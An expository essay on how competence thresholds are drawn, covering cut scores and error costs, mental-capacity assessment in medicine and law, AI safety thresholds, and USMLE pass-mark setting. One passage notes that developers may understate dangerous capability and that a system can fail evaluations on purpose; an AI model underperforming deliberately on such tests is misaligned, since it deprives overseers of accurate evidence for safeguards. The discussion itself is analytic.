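# How capability and competence thresholds for AI systems are set, and who sets them

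## What a competence threshold is and how a line gets drawn

A competence threshold is the level of ability at which a person or machine gains, loses or changes its authority to do something. Driving tests, medical licensing examinations and the clinical assessments used to decide whether a patient may refuse surgery all include one. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now include them too. Developers of the most capable models promise extra safeguards when a model reaches specified levels of dangerous ability. Some legislators impose duties based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators of self-driving cars have to state how well a car must drive before it may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

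### Capability, competence, capacity and eligibility

Suppose a man of eighty in the early stages of dementia still drives. His *capability* is what he can do under stated conditions. For example, he can keep his lane and stop in time at thirty miles an hour on a dry road in daylight. Calling him *competent* to drive means that he meets a standard, and he may meet it for the half-mile to the shop but not for a motorway at night. His *eligibility* is whether he meets the formal conditions. He does, because he holds a valid licence, which he would still hold if he became unable to drive.

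Suppose he sells the car to a neighbour. A court may later have to decide whether he had the *capacity* to do so, meaning the legal or clinical standing to make a decision or bear a duty. At common law, this depends on whether he could understand the general nature of the transaction, according to *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making*, a survey of English law from before the Mental Capacity Act 2005. He could therefore have the capacity to sell the car even if he was unfit to drive it.

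Legal standing does not always match ability. *Competence* (2018), an encyclopedia entry on the term in health care, mentions a driver with dementia who keeps the legal right to drive but can no longer do so safely, and an adolescent who is able to make a medical decision but has no legal standing to make it.

Usage varies among writers in medicine and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* uses "competence" and "capacity" interchangeably, but notes that the legal sense tends to attach to "capacity" in Britain and to "competence" in the United States. The Law Commission of Ontario repeats a remark that there are as many working definitions of mental capacity as there are jurisdictions. The sense of competence given above is close to one that the encyclopedia quotes from Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, who wrote a standard work on consent to treatment.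 They consider a patient competent when her abilities are "sufficiently intact" for others to honour her decisions, and the word "sufficiently" implies a threshold.

### Status tests, functional tests and proxies

The easiest way to sort people is by a category they belong to. Murray (2017), in *Mental capacity*, calls this a status test and gives the voting age as an example. Age is easy to measure, so it serves as a proxy for a new voter's grasp of politics, which nobody examines. Murray grants that such tests are useful where an authority needs speed and simplicity across a whole population.

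Status tests, which judge competence by the category a person belongs to, work badly when the category is a poor guide to the person. English lawyers once classed married women as legally incapable, along with minors and people of unsound mind. Under the Lunacy Act 1890, certain detained patients automatically lost control of their property, without any inquiry into what they could manage. The Law Commission, which proposes reforms to the law of England and Wales, rejected a status test as unfair and stigmatising during the work that led to the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

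It chose a functional test. An assessor examines the abilities that a particular decision requires, when the person has to make it, so the same patient may pass for one decision and fail for another. This takes more work than checking a birth certificate and leaves more to the assessor's judgement. An outcome test, which asks only whether the patient's choice was reasonable, would be simpler. Murray objects that a doctor who proposes a treatment already thinks it reasonable, so the result depends as much on the doctor as on the patient.

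Proxies also appear outside status tests. Legislators who worry about dangerous AI models may write their rule in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the model can do. Even a functional test involves some inference. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, point out that every test is only a sample of the questions an examiner could ask. A driving examiner, for example, sees only one drive on a few local streets.

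There are therefore two lines to draw. In *Some Thoughts on the Use of Decision Theory to Set Cutoff Scores*, van der Linden separates the standard, which is how much of a subject a student must command, from the cut-off score, which is used to infer from an imperfect test whether the student meets that standard. If the standard is 80 per cent of the subject, the best cut-off on a forty-question test need not be 32. He argues that treating the two lines as one assumes the test has no measurement error. An AI safety rule likewise combines a level of danger that matters with an evaluation score that is supposed to indicate it.

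### Who writes the line, who measures, who acts

The standard-setter defines the threshold, the assessor measures ability against it, and the decision-maker acts on the result. For a driving licence, these may be a government department, an examiner and a licensing office. In a disputed case of mental capacity, doctors give evidence about what the patient can understand. The judge then decides whether the patient has capacity in law, and does so as a lay person rather than a medical expert.

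More than one body may take part in setting the standard. For school tests, Zieky and Perie recommend that panels of educators propose a provisional cut score, which policymakers then adopt or change. The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy (FSBPT) in the United States describes a narrower power of revision, in which a governing board that finds the experts' cut score unacceptable typically moves it by no more than one standard error of measurement, an estimate of how far chance alone shifts a candidate's score.

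Sometimes the same company writes a safety threshold for its own model, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who rejects a finding of capacity may think that the assessor used the instrument badly, that the instrument is a poor measure of the standard, or that the theory behind the standard leaves out something important. A retest by a more careful assessor would address only the first complaint.

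### From degrees to yes or no

Most abilities come in degrees, but permissions are usually either granted or withheld. Hospital staff, for example, need to know who has the final say over a treatment. So somebody has to choose a point on the scale and convert what Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, calls "evidence that is a matter of degree" into a positive or negative decision. Learner's permits and other graded schemes make the change less abrupt, but each grade has its own boundary.

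A person's level of ability is a question of fact, but den Hartogh (2015) insists in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that deciding it is enough is a normative judgement about how others ought to treat her. Requiring perfect ability would not avoid that judgement, since hardly anyone would then count as competent to decide anything. In medical cases, den Hartogh would drop the threshold and openly weigh a patient's ability against the likely harm, her own values and the injury of overruling her. That seems workable for one patient, but it is much harder to see how an authority could do it for every applicant for a driving licence, or how a developer could do it when it has to announce a rule before the model exists.

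Any cut produces two kinds of mistakes. A false pass clears someone who falls short of the standard, and a false fail rejects someone who meets it. CREATE (2022), a report on the algorithms that select airline passengers for extra screening, explains that the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so no cut avoids both mistakes. Moving the cut reduces one kind and increases the other. A better test can reduce both, though never to zero.

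In a hypothetical case, a regulator must approve or reject 1,000 AI systems for a job. Of these, 700 are safe and 300 are unsafe, but the regulator sees only their test scores. With a low passing score, 95 per cent of the safe systems and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones would pass. A higher passing score would reduce those shares to 80 per cent and 10 per cent.

| | Low cut | High cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
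| Safe systems that pass | 665 | 560 |
| Safe systems that fail (false fails) | 35 | 140 |
| Unsafe systems that pass (false passes) | 90 | 30 |
| Total cost if each error costs 1 | 125 | 170 |
| Total cost if a false pass costs 5 and a false fail 1 | 485 | 290 |

If both kinds of error count equally, the low cut is better, with 125 errors against 170. If a false pass counts five times as much, the low cut scores 90 × 5 + 35 = 485 and the high cut 30 × 5 + 140 = 290, so the high cut is better. The systems and their abilities are the same in both calculations, and only the weight given to a false pass has changed.

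Moving from the low cut to the high one prevents 60 false passes and creates 105 false fails. The high cut is therefore better if a false pass is more than 1.75 times (105/60) as bad as a false fail, a ratio well below five. Two regulators could agree on every measurement and still draw different lines because one put the ratio at 1.5 and the other at 2.

The best cut-off also depends on the mix of candidates. Van der Linden shows that it tends to fall when most candidates are able and to rise when few are. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 systems were safe, with the same pass rates as before. The low cut would then give 30 false passes and 45 false fails, and the high cut 10 and 180. Even if each false pass counted as five times as bad as a false fail, the low cut would be better, with a weighted total of 195 against 230. The regulator therefore needs a rough estimate of how many systems are unsafe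 before testing any, and for a new kind of system that estimate may be little better than a guess.

The documentation of scikit-learn, a software library for machine learning, uses this five-to-one ratio in a credit-scoring example, where accepting a bad borrower costs on average five times as much as turning away a good one. The software finds the cut-off that minimises the total cost, but somebody had to supply the ratio. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, by Charles Elkan, shows how to avoid economically incoherent sets of costs, which is a useful check but still leaves many coherent ratios to choose from.

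In some fields, such as aviation, the choice is easy, because passing a pilot who deserves to fail is plainly worse than failing one who deserves to pass. The choice is harder in schools. Some people think failing marginal students punishes them for the faults of the educational system, while others think passing them without the skills harms both them and society. Zieky and Perie call the choice between these views "a matter of values, not of empirical truth". The two errors also often harm different people. In the invented case, false passes would mainly harm the public, while false fails would mainly harm developers and the customers who go without a good product.

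The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point about ability and stakes with a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school, though someone might fairly demand more skill when the place depends on it. Some ethicists similarly demand more competence of patients who face risky choices.

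### Permission thresholds and restriction thresholds

The regulator's cutoff is a permission threshold, which a system must reach before it may do the job. A restriction threshold triggers safeguards or limits when a person or system reaches it. For example, security agencies put travellers on a watch list if their scores are high enough. AI developers' dangerous-capability levels are also restriction thresholds. A model that could give real help to someone making a chemical weapon, for instance, might need tighter security.

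A cautious standard-setter raises a permission threshold, so that fewer weak candidates pass, and lowers a restriction threshold, so that safeguards start earlier. A false pass at a restriction threshold occurs when a dangerous model scores below the line and the safeguards aren't applied.

Developers also have an incentive to overstate a model's ability at a permission threshold and understate it at a restriction threshold. For example, the maker of a chemistry model would want it to look expert to whoever certifies laboratory software, but less expert to whoever tests for weapons risk. The incentive alone does not show that any developer has acted on it.

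But one of the two temptations is harder to guard against than the other. Den Hartogh notes that when a person gets a sum right, we can reasonably trust that he is able to do it, whereas a wrong answer only indicates that he is not, though the evidence grows stronger if he keeps failing in all sorts of circumstances. At a permission threshold the developer needs successes, which are hard to produce without the ability unless the questions have leaked or the system has practised heavily on the test itself. At a restriction threshold the convenient result is a failure, which an assessor can produce by wording the tasks badly, allowing too little time or giving up after a few attempts. The system can also fail on purpose and be no less competent, as *Competence* notes of people taking examinations. A low score on a test of dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing,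 unless the assessor tried hard to get a high score.

The effect of a threshold also depends on the default that applies when evidence is thin. A learner driver may not drive alone until she passes her test. An adult patient keeps the authority to decide until someone shows that he lacks the ability, and den Hartogh defends this presumption by arguing that people can treat one another as moral equals only if they make it. Under a restriction threshold, a model normally stays unrestricted until a test shows that it has reached the line. A test too weak to detect the capability therefore favours the developer, unless the standard-setter puts the burden of proof on the developer.

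Do people discover such a line, as a fact about the ability or the task, or do they choose it? If they choose it, who may do so?

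## Deciding whether a patient can decide

Doctors face both questions when a patient refuses a treatment they think he needs. An adult with decision-making capacity may generally refuse even life-saving surgery. If the patient lacks capacity, a relative, a court or the medical team may decide for him. Doubtful cases are common. *Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which 2.8 per cent of healthy elderly adults, 26 per cent of medical inpatients and 44 per cent of nursing-home residents lacked capacity.

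Fogal and Schwan also invent a patient to show how hard the judgement can be. Hansel is forty, with diabetes, respiratory disease and a history of moderate paranoia and mania. An infection in his big toe gave him sepsis, which antibiotics have dealt with. Another episode would almost certainly kill him, so his doctors want to amputate the toe as the only sure way to clear the infection. Hansel refuses because he distrusts the doctors, partly due to his paranoia, does not believe the operation is necessary, and dislikes the idea of losing a toe.

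### The four abilities and the Mental Capacity Act

In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso proposed what became the standard list of abilities to assess: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice.

To check *understanding*, a doctor explains the infection, the operation and the alternatives, and asks Hansel to repeat them in his own words. He may do this well and still lack *appreciation*, the ability to see that the information applies to himself. For example, he may know that infections like his kill people but not believe that his own could. The assessor would want to know why. If another surgeon once told him that amputation is overused, he is disagreeing with his doctors, which patients are allowed to do. If he thinks the team invented the infection to harm him, his illness is keeping him from recognizing the facts of his own case.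 *Reasoning* means comparing the options and their consequences in light of what he cares about, though his conclusion need not be sensible. *Expressing a choice* means settling on an answer and making it known.

The last ability, communicating, is included for a practical reason. Fogal and Schwan point out that without it nobody can tell whether a patient has the other three abilities, although it is not itself part of governing oneself. An assessor can therefore mistake a loss of speech for a loss of judgement. *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia*, a scoping review of people whose speech or comprehension is impaired by brain damage, suggests that adapted ways of communicating may reduce the risk of underestimating these patients, though the evidence so far is limited.

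In England and Wales, section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out the test. A person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate their decision by any means. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or the other, or of not deciding. Staff must explain it in a way that suits the person, who need only remember it for long enough to decide. Other sections of the Act add that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain must cause the inability, and that an unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity.

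Hansel has no trouble retaining the information or saying no. The Act has no separate heading for appreciation, so the question would be whether a man who can recite a risk without believing in it can "use or weigh" it. He probably can if he gives the surgeon's opinion some weight and would still rather accept the risk, but probably cannot if paranoia makes him treat everything the surgeon says as a trick.

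Either way, the finding applies only to this decision at this time, and Hansel might do better after a night's sleep. Neither list specifies how much understanding, appreciation or reasoning is enough.

### A cut-off from the distribution of scores

In the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, published in 1995, Grisso and Appelbaum tried to measure these abilities. They compared people hospitalised with schizophrenia, major depression or ischaemic heart disease, and matched each group with people from the community who did not have that illness.

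The researchers used three instruments. In Understanding of Treatment Disclosures, participants heard a description of a disorder and its treatments and then paraphrased it. In Thinking Rationally About Treatment, participants considered an imaginary patient's choice. The researchers scored how they sought information, traced consequences and compared options, and recorded whether they could state a choice. Perceptions of Disorder measured appreciation, meaning whether patients acknowledged that they were ill and that treatment might help. The healthy volunteers could not take this test because they had no disorder.

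The researchers had no independent record of who was truly incompetent, so they set their cut-offs statistically, counting a score as impaired if it was unusually low compared with others in the study. On each instrument, roughly a quarter of the patients with schizophrenia scored below the cut-off. These were not always the same people, and 52 per cent scored below it on at least one instrument. The share who did so was about 24 per cent among patients with depression, 12 per cent among those with heart disease and 4 per cent among the community volunteers.

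Nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia scored above the cutoff on every ability, which is good evidence against presuming from the diagnosis alone that a patient can't decide. But the share who counted as impaired depended on which abilities the assessor required. A hospital that required only understanding would have doubted the capacity of about a quarter of these patients, compared with about half if it required all the abilities.

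A statistical cut-off only identifies people who score much lower than others, and they may still score high enough to make the decision in front of them. Grisso and Appelbaum did not present an impaired score as a finding of legal incompetence. The clinical interview they developed from the study, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, has no pass mark, and the clinician has to judge what the scores mean for the patient. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a scoping review of thirty publications, found that this interview was the most frequently used method.

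### Does society make people incompetent?

In 1979 the American philosopher Daniel Wikler asked why there should be a threshold at all. He was writing about whether the state may restrict people with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good. One possible reason is that they are less intelligent than the average adult and so make more harmful mistakes. But the average adult is also less intelligent than a gifted one, so by the same reasoning the gifted could claim the right to manage everybody else's affairs. Most people who accept the first kind of control would reject the second, so they need a reason that does not rest on comparing abilities.

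On a threshold view, a person is competent if she has enough intelligence for certain tasks in life, such as signing a lease or looking after money. Intelligence beyond that does not make her more competent. The average adult and the gifted one both have enough, while someone with a mild intellectual disability may not.

Wikler then argued that society largely determines how hard the tasks are. If a legislature required leases in plain language and gave every tenant a month to withdraw, some people who had been incompetent to sign a lease would become competent without any change in their minds. The legislature could also let contracts grow so complicated that only gifted people could follow them, which would make the average adult incompetent to sign one. Simpler arrangements might be less convenient for able people, but harder ones would deprive other people of their liberty. Wikler concluded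 that where the threshold is set raises a question of justice, which measuring intelligence cannot answer.

The argument works better for leases than for Hansel's toe, because a legislature cannot make sepsis less dangerous. But hospital managers still decide how long the explanation lasts, who gives it and whether a friend may sit in.

Barbara Secker (1993), in *Mental Competency and the Autonomy of Patients*, calls competence "socially constructed", meaning that social factors at least partly determine it. Society shapes the standard according to its values, and it can give or withhold the help a person needs to meet it. She excludes some patients from this claim, such as the irreversibly comatose, who have no ability that others could strengthen or undermine.

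Secker describes an elderly widow, Mrs G., who wanted to go home after breaking her hip. She could not cook or get to the toilet without assistance, and she could not afford live-in help. She denied that the risks were serious, and her assessors thought she failed to appreciate them. They found her incompetent to choose where to live and sent her to a nursing home. Mr W., aged 81 and partly modelled on a real patient, could not write a cheque or remember the state of his finances. But he knew where to find the information and could spot errors in a cheque someone else had written, and his family and bank manager helped him. His assessors found him competent to manage his estate. The two faced different decisions, so the comparison doesn't prove that help led to the different findings. But Mr W. would have struggled without it.

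In her later dissertation, *Medico-Legal Jurisdiction Over Human Decision-Making* (2001), she accepts that some biological properties are necessary for competence but argues that they are not sufficient, because competence is a relation between a person and her social circumstances. She also sees signs that elderly and disabled women face an excess risk of being assessed and of being found incompetent. She thinks health-care practitioners should stop assessing competence altogether.

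The opposing view treats competence as a cognitive feature of the patient. Secker quotes Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, who were troubled that two physicians using the same model could reach opposite verdicts on one patient. If competence is an attribute of persons, they argued, it should change when the person changes, not when physicians disagree about theory. This demand is fair, since a patient who gains or loses legal powers whenever her psychiatrist changes has reason to complain. A constructionist needs a way to say that one of the psychiatrists was wrong.

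Fogal and Schwan take a distinction from the philosophy of action that settles part of the dispute. A sleeping cellist has the general ability to play, which depends largely on her own talents, but she has the specific ability to play now only if she also has the opportunity. Culver and Gert can therefore be right that Mr W.'s general abilities are his own, and Secker can be right that his family and banker gave him the specific ability to run his affairs. Neither claim determines how well he must run his affairs for others to leave him alone.

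### Should riskier choices need more ability?

One answer is to require more capacity when the decision is more dangerous. In *Re T*, a 1992 case about refusing medical treatment, an English court said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Clinicians often work this way. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study across three jurisdictions, several hospital psychiatrists spoke of a sliding scale or of shifting the threshold. In one case, a first assessor found that a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist explained that certain foods carried less risk of choking than the staff had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

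This practice is intuitive. Fogal and Schwan give Hansel a counterpart, Gretel, who has the same infection, the same paranoia and the same reasons for refusing. The only difference is that doctors could treat another bout of sepsis in Gretel. Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should accept Gretel's refusal but not Hansel's. Under a fixed threshold, the doctors would have to accept both refusals or neither, because the two patients have identical abilities.

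If Hansel agrees to the amputation, which is the safe choice, he might meet the lower standard for consent but not the higher one for refusal. He would then be competent to agree with his doctors but not to disagree with them. Critics call this incoherent, because a patient has to understand what will happen both with and without the operation to make either choice rationally.

Some defenders accept the asymmetry as odd but tolerable. Others hold that consenting and refusing are separate decisions with separate standards. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, discusses the philosopher Ian Wilks's example supporting varying standards. A moderately skilled acrobat may be competent to walk a tightrope with a net but not without one, though his skill is the same. Pugh replies that walking a tightrope well includes not getting hurt, whereas people can make decisions competently and still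 choose something harmful. On his account, the example assumes the link between competence and safety that the critics reject.

Den Hartogh's neater reply is that risk belongs to the choice as a whole, not to one of the answers. If Hansel lacks the ability to choose between keeping and losing the toe, his consent is as invalid as his refusal, and a representative would have to agree to the operation even if Hansel changed his mind and consented. The asymmetry seems to exist only because doctors seldom check the capacity of patients who agree with them. This removes the incoherence, but it implies that many patients whose consent doctors now accept might fail an assessment if they had one.

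Another approach is to keep the standard fixed and require better evidence when more is at stake. Pugh would have Hansel's doctors bring in another specialist, talk to people who know Hansel and perhaps use a psychometric test. He prefers this to raising the standard because a higher standard would produce more false fails, and forcing surgery on a man who could decide for himself is also a grave wrong. More thorough assessment takes time and may distress the patient, so Pugh would reserve it for riskier decisions. Like van der Linden on examinations, he separates the standard from the test of whether someone meets it.

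The proposal would improve many assessments, but some patients will still be borderline after the specialists have finished. The assessor must then decide which error to risk, and it seems that the prospect of Hansel's death should influence that decision.

Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on that question. Of these, 22 supported a threshold that varies with risk, 12 supported varying only the evidence required, and 7 supported neither. The most common argument in favour, made in 17 publications, was that variation fits existing practice or ordinary ideas of competence. The two leading objections, asymmetry and paternalism, appeared in 11 publications each. These counts are a weak guide to who is right, since one critic wrote three of the 12 publications that supported varying only the evidence, and Kim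 himself wrote one of the 22 that supported a varying threshold. A more useful finding is that writers who defined competence purely by abilities within the person tended to reject a varying threshold, while those who also counted outside circumstances tended to accept one.

### Proposals to do without the line

Den Hartogh argues for dropping the threshold and weighing the considerations openly by challenging people who would set it by ability alone. If welfare is irrelevant and only control over one's own life matters, he asks, why require more than the ability to tell the options apart and pick one? Any stricter requirement seems to bring in a concern for how the choice turns out. Some philosophers answer that autonomy requires more than picking, because it means shaping a life around lasting values. But then the assessor must also judge how much a decision matters to those values and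 whether it fits them, which again goes beyond ability. Den Hartogh concedes that the law may still be safer with a rule based only on abilities, because outsiders are bad at judging a person's real interests.

Fogal and Schwan press the objection using two patients, Hansel and Gretel, whose decisions are equally autonomous. Doctors usually say that a patient's capacity shows whether his decision is autonomous, and that an autonomous decision must stand. But if Hansel lacks capacity because he might die, then "capacity" measures danger as well as autonomy, and his doctors are overruling him for his own good while claiming never to do so. The finding that he lacks capacity can't justify overruling him, because it is itself the result of weighing his abilities against the danger.

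They would replace it with a validated scale of how autonomous a decision is, and have doctors openly weigh the result against the patient's welfare and values. Above some point on the scale, the patient's decision would stand whatever the risk. They expect most adults to reach that point, but somebody would still have to set it. They also confine the proposal to clinical ethics and leave the law aside. Openness would help Hansel, who could at least dispute the real reason for the surgery. But a yes-or-no finding would help him in another way, because a court can overturn it more easily than a doctor's weighing of several considerations. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (Roberts, 2017) argues that such findings also protect patients, because a patient who has shown competence for a decision gains a right against further checks and delays as well as against a final veto.

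Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities poses a more radical challenge by giving people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that a state may not take away a person's legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills, even after a functional test. It objected that states apply such tests mainly to disabled people, and that assessors cannot be presumed to judge the inner workings of a mind accurately. It also denied that mental capacity is an objective, naturally occurring phenomenon. The committee said that states should replace substitute decision-makers with support for people making their own decisions, and that where nobody can establish what a person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

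Under this reading, Hansel's doctors could offer him an independent adviser, a second opinion and more time. If he still refused, they would seem to have no ground to operate. Some governments and scholars dispute the committee's interpretation, largely because in cases like his, respecting the refusal could mean letting a man die because of a delusion that treatment might lift. The United Kingdom ratified the convention in 2009, but its courts still apply the 2005 Act. The committee has nonetheless exposed an assumption that the other critics mostly share, that a person whose ability is low enough can lose the final say.

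### Giving the four-ability test to an AI system

Appelbaum and Grisso drew up the four abilities with human patients in mind, and we must largely infer what a test of them would show about an AI system. If an assessor gave a capable language model Hansel's notes and interviewed it as the patient, the model could probably restate the diagnosis, compare the dangers of operating and waiting, relate them to a wish to keep the toe, and announce a decision. Judged on the transcript alone, it might well pass the tests of understanding, reasoning and expressing a choice.

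With a human patient, the assessor treats good answers as evidence of a wider ability. Someone who can explain sepsis in his own words will usually also notice when his foot gets worse and call a nurse. Good answers are much weaker evidence of that ability in a model trained on large amounts of medical writing, which may include consent forms and published capacity interviews. The model's fluency could lead an assessor to overlook a lack of ability. Aphasia can cause the opposite mistake in human patients by hiding an ability they still have.

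In a better test, the assessor could add a new antibiotic that makes surgery unnecessary, put a contradiction in the notes, or reword the question several times, and check whether the model's answers change when they should and only then. Consistent success would be evidence of understanding and reasoning, at least as abilities to perform these tasks. It would not show that the model has experiences, which the four-ability test does not measure in people either.

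Appreciation is harder to transfer because it requires having a situation of one's own. The model has no toe and no infection, so, like the healthy volunteers in the MacArthur study, it has no disorder to acknowledge. If it said that it was afraid of dying from sepsis, the answer would count against it. An assessor could instead ask about something that does concern the system, such as its developer's plan to retrain or withdraw it, and check the answer against the developer's records. An accurate answer would show that the system has some correct information about its circumstances, but an interview cannot establish whether the outcome could be good or bad *for* the system.

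It is also unclear whose values the model would be reasoning from. Den Hartogh describes competence as the ability to judge a proposal by one's own stable and coherent values, and Roberts requires the capacity to form and revise a life plan. A model that adopts whatever priorities its instructions contain may reason well from each set without having values of its own.

Even a clear pass would at most give the system a claim to make decisions about itself. Most proposals to give AI authority in medicine concern decisions about other people, and the four abilities were never meant to show that anyone is fit to make those. A surgeon has to pass medical examinations, with a pass mark that someone has set, because appreciating her own illness wouldn't show that she is fit to operate on a patient.

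## Setting the pass mark for a medical licence

Most doctors in the United States have to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before they can practise. The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners, both non-profits, own the exam. Students usually take Step 1, on the science behind medicine, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, on diagnosing and treating patients, while they are still at medical school. They take Step 3 after they graduate, usually while working in a hospital under supervision. The states grant the licences, so formally the exam's owners only recommend a pass mark.

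### Who moves the mark

The latest change came in June 2025, when the exam's Management Committee raised the pass mark for Step 2 from 214 to 218 points on a three-digit scale. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) appeared on 16 June, giving candidates about two weeks' warning.

The committee includes people with experience on state medical boards, teachers from medical schools and hospital training programmes, practising doctors, residents (doctors in hospital training) and members of the public. In 2021 it had two public members and one resident, according to USMLE.

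Before deciding, the committee saw recommendations from panels of doctors and educators with no ties to the exam, who had met that March and April. It also saw surveys that asked residency directors, medical teachers, state licensing officials and candidates whether the existing mark was appropriate. Staff supplied figures on trends in candidates' performance and on the precision of the scores, which affects how many people pass or fail by chance.

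USMLE gave only a general reason for the rise. It reviews each mark every three or four years so that the mark reflects current expectations of the knowledge and skill that good care requires. The announcement did not include the marks the panels had recommended or explain why the committee chose a rise of four points.

The Step 1 pass mark has changed less. USMLE's *Change to Step 1 Passing Standard begins January 26, 2022* (2021) announced a rise from 194 to 196. USMLE's *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1* (2024) reports that the committee reviewed the mark in December 2024, using the same kinds of evidence, and kept it at 196. Since January 2022, candidates have received only a pass or a fail on Step 1, so scores of 150 and 195 are both reported as a fail.

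The people who know enough to set a pass mark often have a stake in where it is set. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) explain in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* that experienced practitioners may prefer a high mark because it keeps competitors out, while teachers may prefer a low one because their students' results reflect on them. Newly licensed doctors may want later candidates to face the same hurdle they did, or may want to abolish the exam. One recommendation is to give these three groups equal places on the panel.

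A licensing exam is meant to protect patients from unqualified doctors, so the public has the most at stake. But a lay person can't estimate how many weak candidates would know the right dose of a blood thinner. Margolis and colleagues suggest representing the public's interests through the panel's instructions or through the body that approves the result. USMLE does the latter by putting lay members on the committee, though doctors and educators still write the recommendation the committee votes on.

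### The Angoff method

USMLE describes its panels' work as "content-based", meaning that panellists work from the content of the exam. The most widely used method of this kind in licensing is named after William Angoff, an American specialist in educational testing who described it in 1971. Angoff first proposed that a judge decide, for each question, whether a "minimally acceptable person" could answer it. He described the version that examiners now use, which works with probabilities, in a footnote.

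The panel first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, one who is only just competent enough to start practising. Panellists may also try some of the questions under timed conditions, without the answers, to remind themselves what the exam is like. Each panellist then estimates, for each question, how likely the borderline candidate *would* be to answer correctly. This can be lower than how likely he *should* be to do so, because a nervous candidate may get something wrong that every doctor ought to know.

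Adding up one judge's estimates gives the score that she expects the borderline candidate to get, and the average of the judges' totals is the recommended cut. Suppose three judges rate a five-question test:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

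The average of 3.1, 3.4 and 2.8 is 3.1, or 62 per cent of the five marks. Suppose a senior specialist replaces Judge C. He finds the questions easy and rates them 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 4.0. The average rises to 3.5, or 70 per cent. On a five-question test, a candidate would need four right answers to pass in either case, because scores are whole numbers. On a 200-question exam with the same pattern of ratings, the substitution would raise the pass mark from 124 to 140.

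A larger panel reduces the influence of any one judge. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) gives an example in which thirteen judges rated ten questions twice. Each judge's average fell between 57 and 82 per cent in the first round and between 63 and 79 in the second. The final pass mark was 73.8 per cent. If the judge who averaged 63 had averaged 79 instead, the pass mark would have risen by only about 1.2 points.

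The judges' ratings moved closer together in the second round, as they often do when panellists can compare ratings. Organisers may also show panellists how many real candidates got each question right. But agreement doesn't prove that the panel is right. Cizek cites a review of research on social influence which concluded that discussion can push a group further in the direction it already favoured. Repeating the exercise with a fresh panel is a better check, for programmes that can afford it.

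Averaging also doesn't help if most of the judges err in the same direction. Doctors who qualified long ago may forget how little a beginner knows and expect too much of the borderline candidate. Judges who don't realise how hard candidates cram may expect too little. Examiners still use the method more than any other, although a 1993 report for the National Academy of Education in the United States called it "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges might be unable to form a stable picture of a borderline candidate. The report concerned a national survey of schoolchildren, but the same difficulty could affect a medical panel.

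The *borderline group* method uses real candidates instead of an imaginary one. People who know both the candidates and the subject pick out those they consider borderline, and the median score of that group becomes the pass mark. If supervisors chose nine students and the fifth-best scored 58 per cent, the pass mark would be 58 per cent. Supervisors are used to judging whether a student is ready, which is a more natural task than estimating the probability that a hypothetical student would recognise a rare disease.

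But it can be hard to find enough borderline students. Supervisors may also be swayed by things the exam doesn't measure, such as a student's confidence, or may call students borderline because they barely know them. As in the Angoff method, the pass mark depends on what the judges think is good enough, although here they identify real borderline students instead of imagining one.

### Are all pass marks arbitrary?

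Gene Glass, an American educational statistician, claimed that every attempt to derive a cut score was either "blatantly arbitrary" or rested on arbitrary premises. He made his case in a monograph, *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976), and in a 1978 journal article that started a short but intense dispute.

Glass's most striking evidence came from an experiment by Andrew and Hecht, in which eight judges used two methods to set the pass mark for the same 180-question professional exam. In Ebel's method, judges sort the questions by difficulty and relevance, then say what share of each kind a barely qualified candidate should get right. This gave a pass mark of 69 per cent. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the answers that such a candidate would recognise as wrong and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. This gave 46 per cent. Glass estimated, on rough assumptions about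 the candidates' scores, that 7 per cent would pass under the first mark and 63 per cent under the second.

Part of this gap may come from a defect in Nedelsky's method. A candidate guessing between two remaining answers has a 0.5 chance of being right, and a candidate with only one answer left has a chance of 1, so the method can express nothing in between. Judges are reluctant to say that a weak candidate would certainly be right, and testing specialists suspect that this lowers the pass mark. A licensing board can avoid the problem by using another method, but the experiment still shows that a panel can follow a recognised procedure carefully and get a result that depends heavily on which procedure it used.

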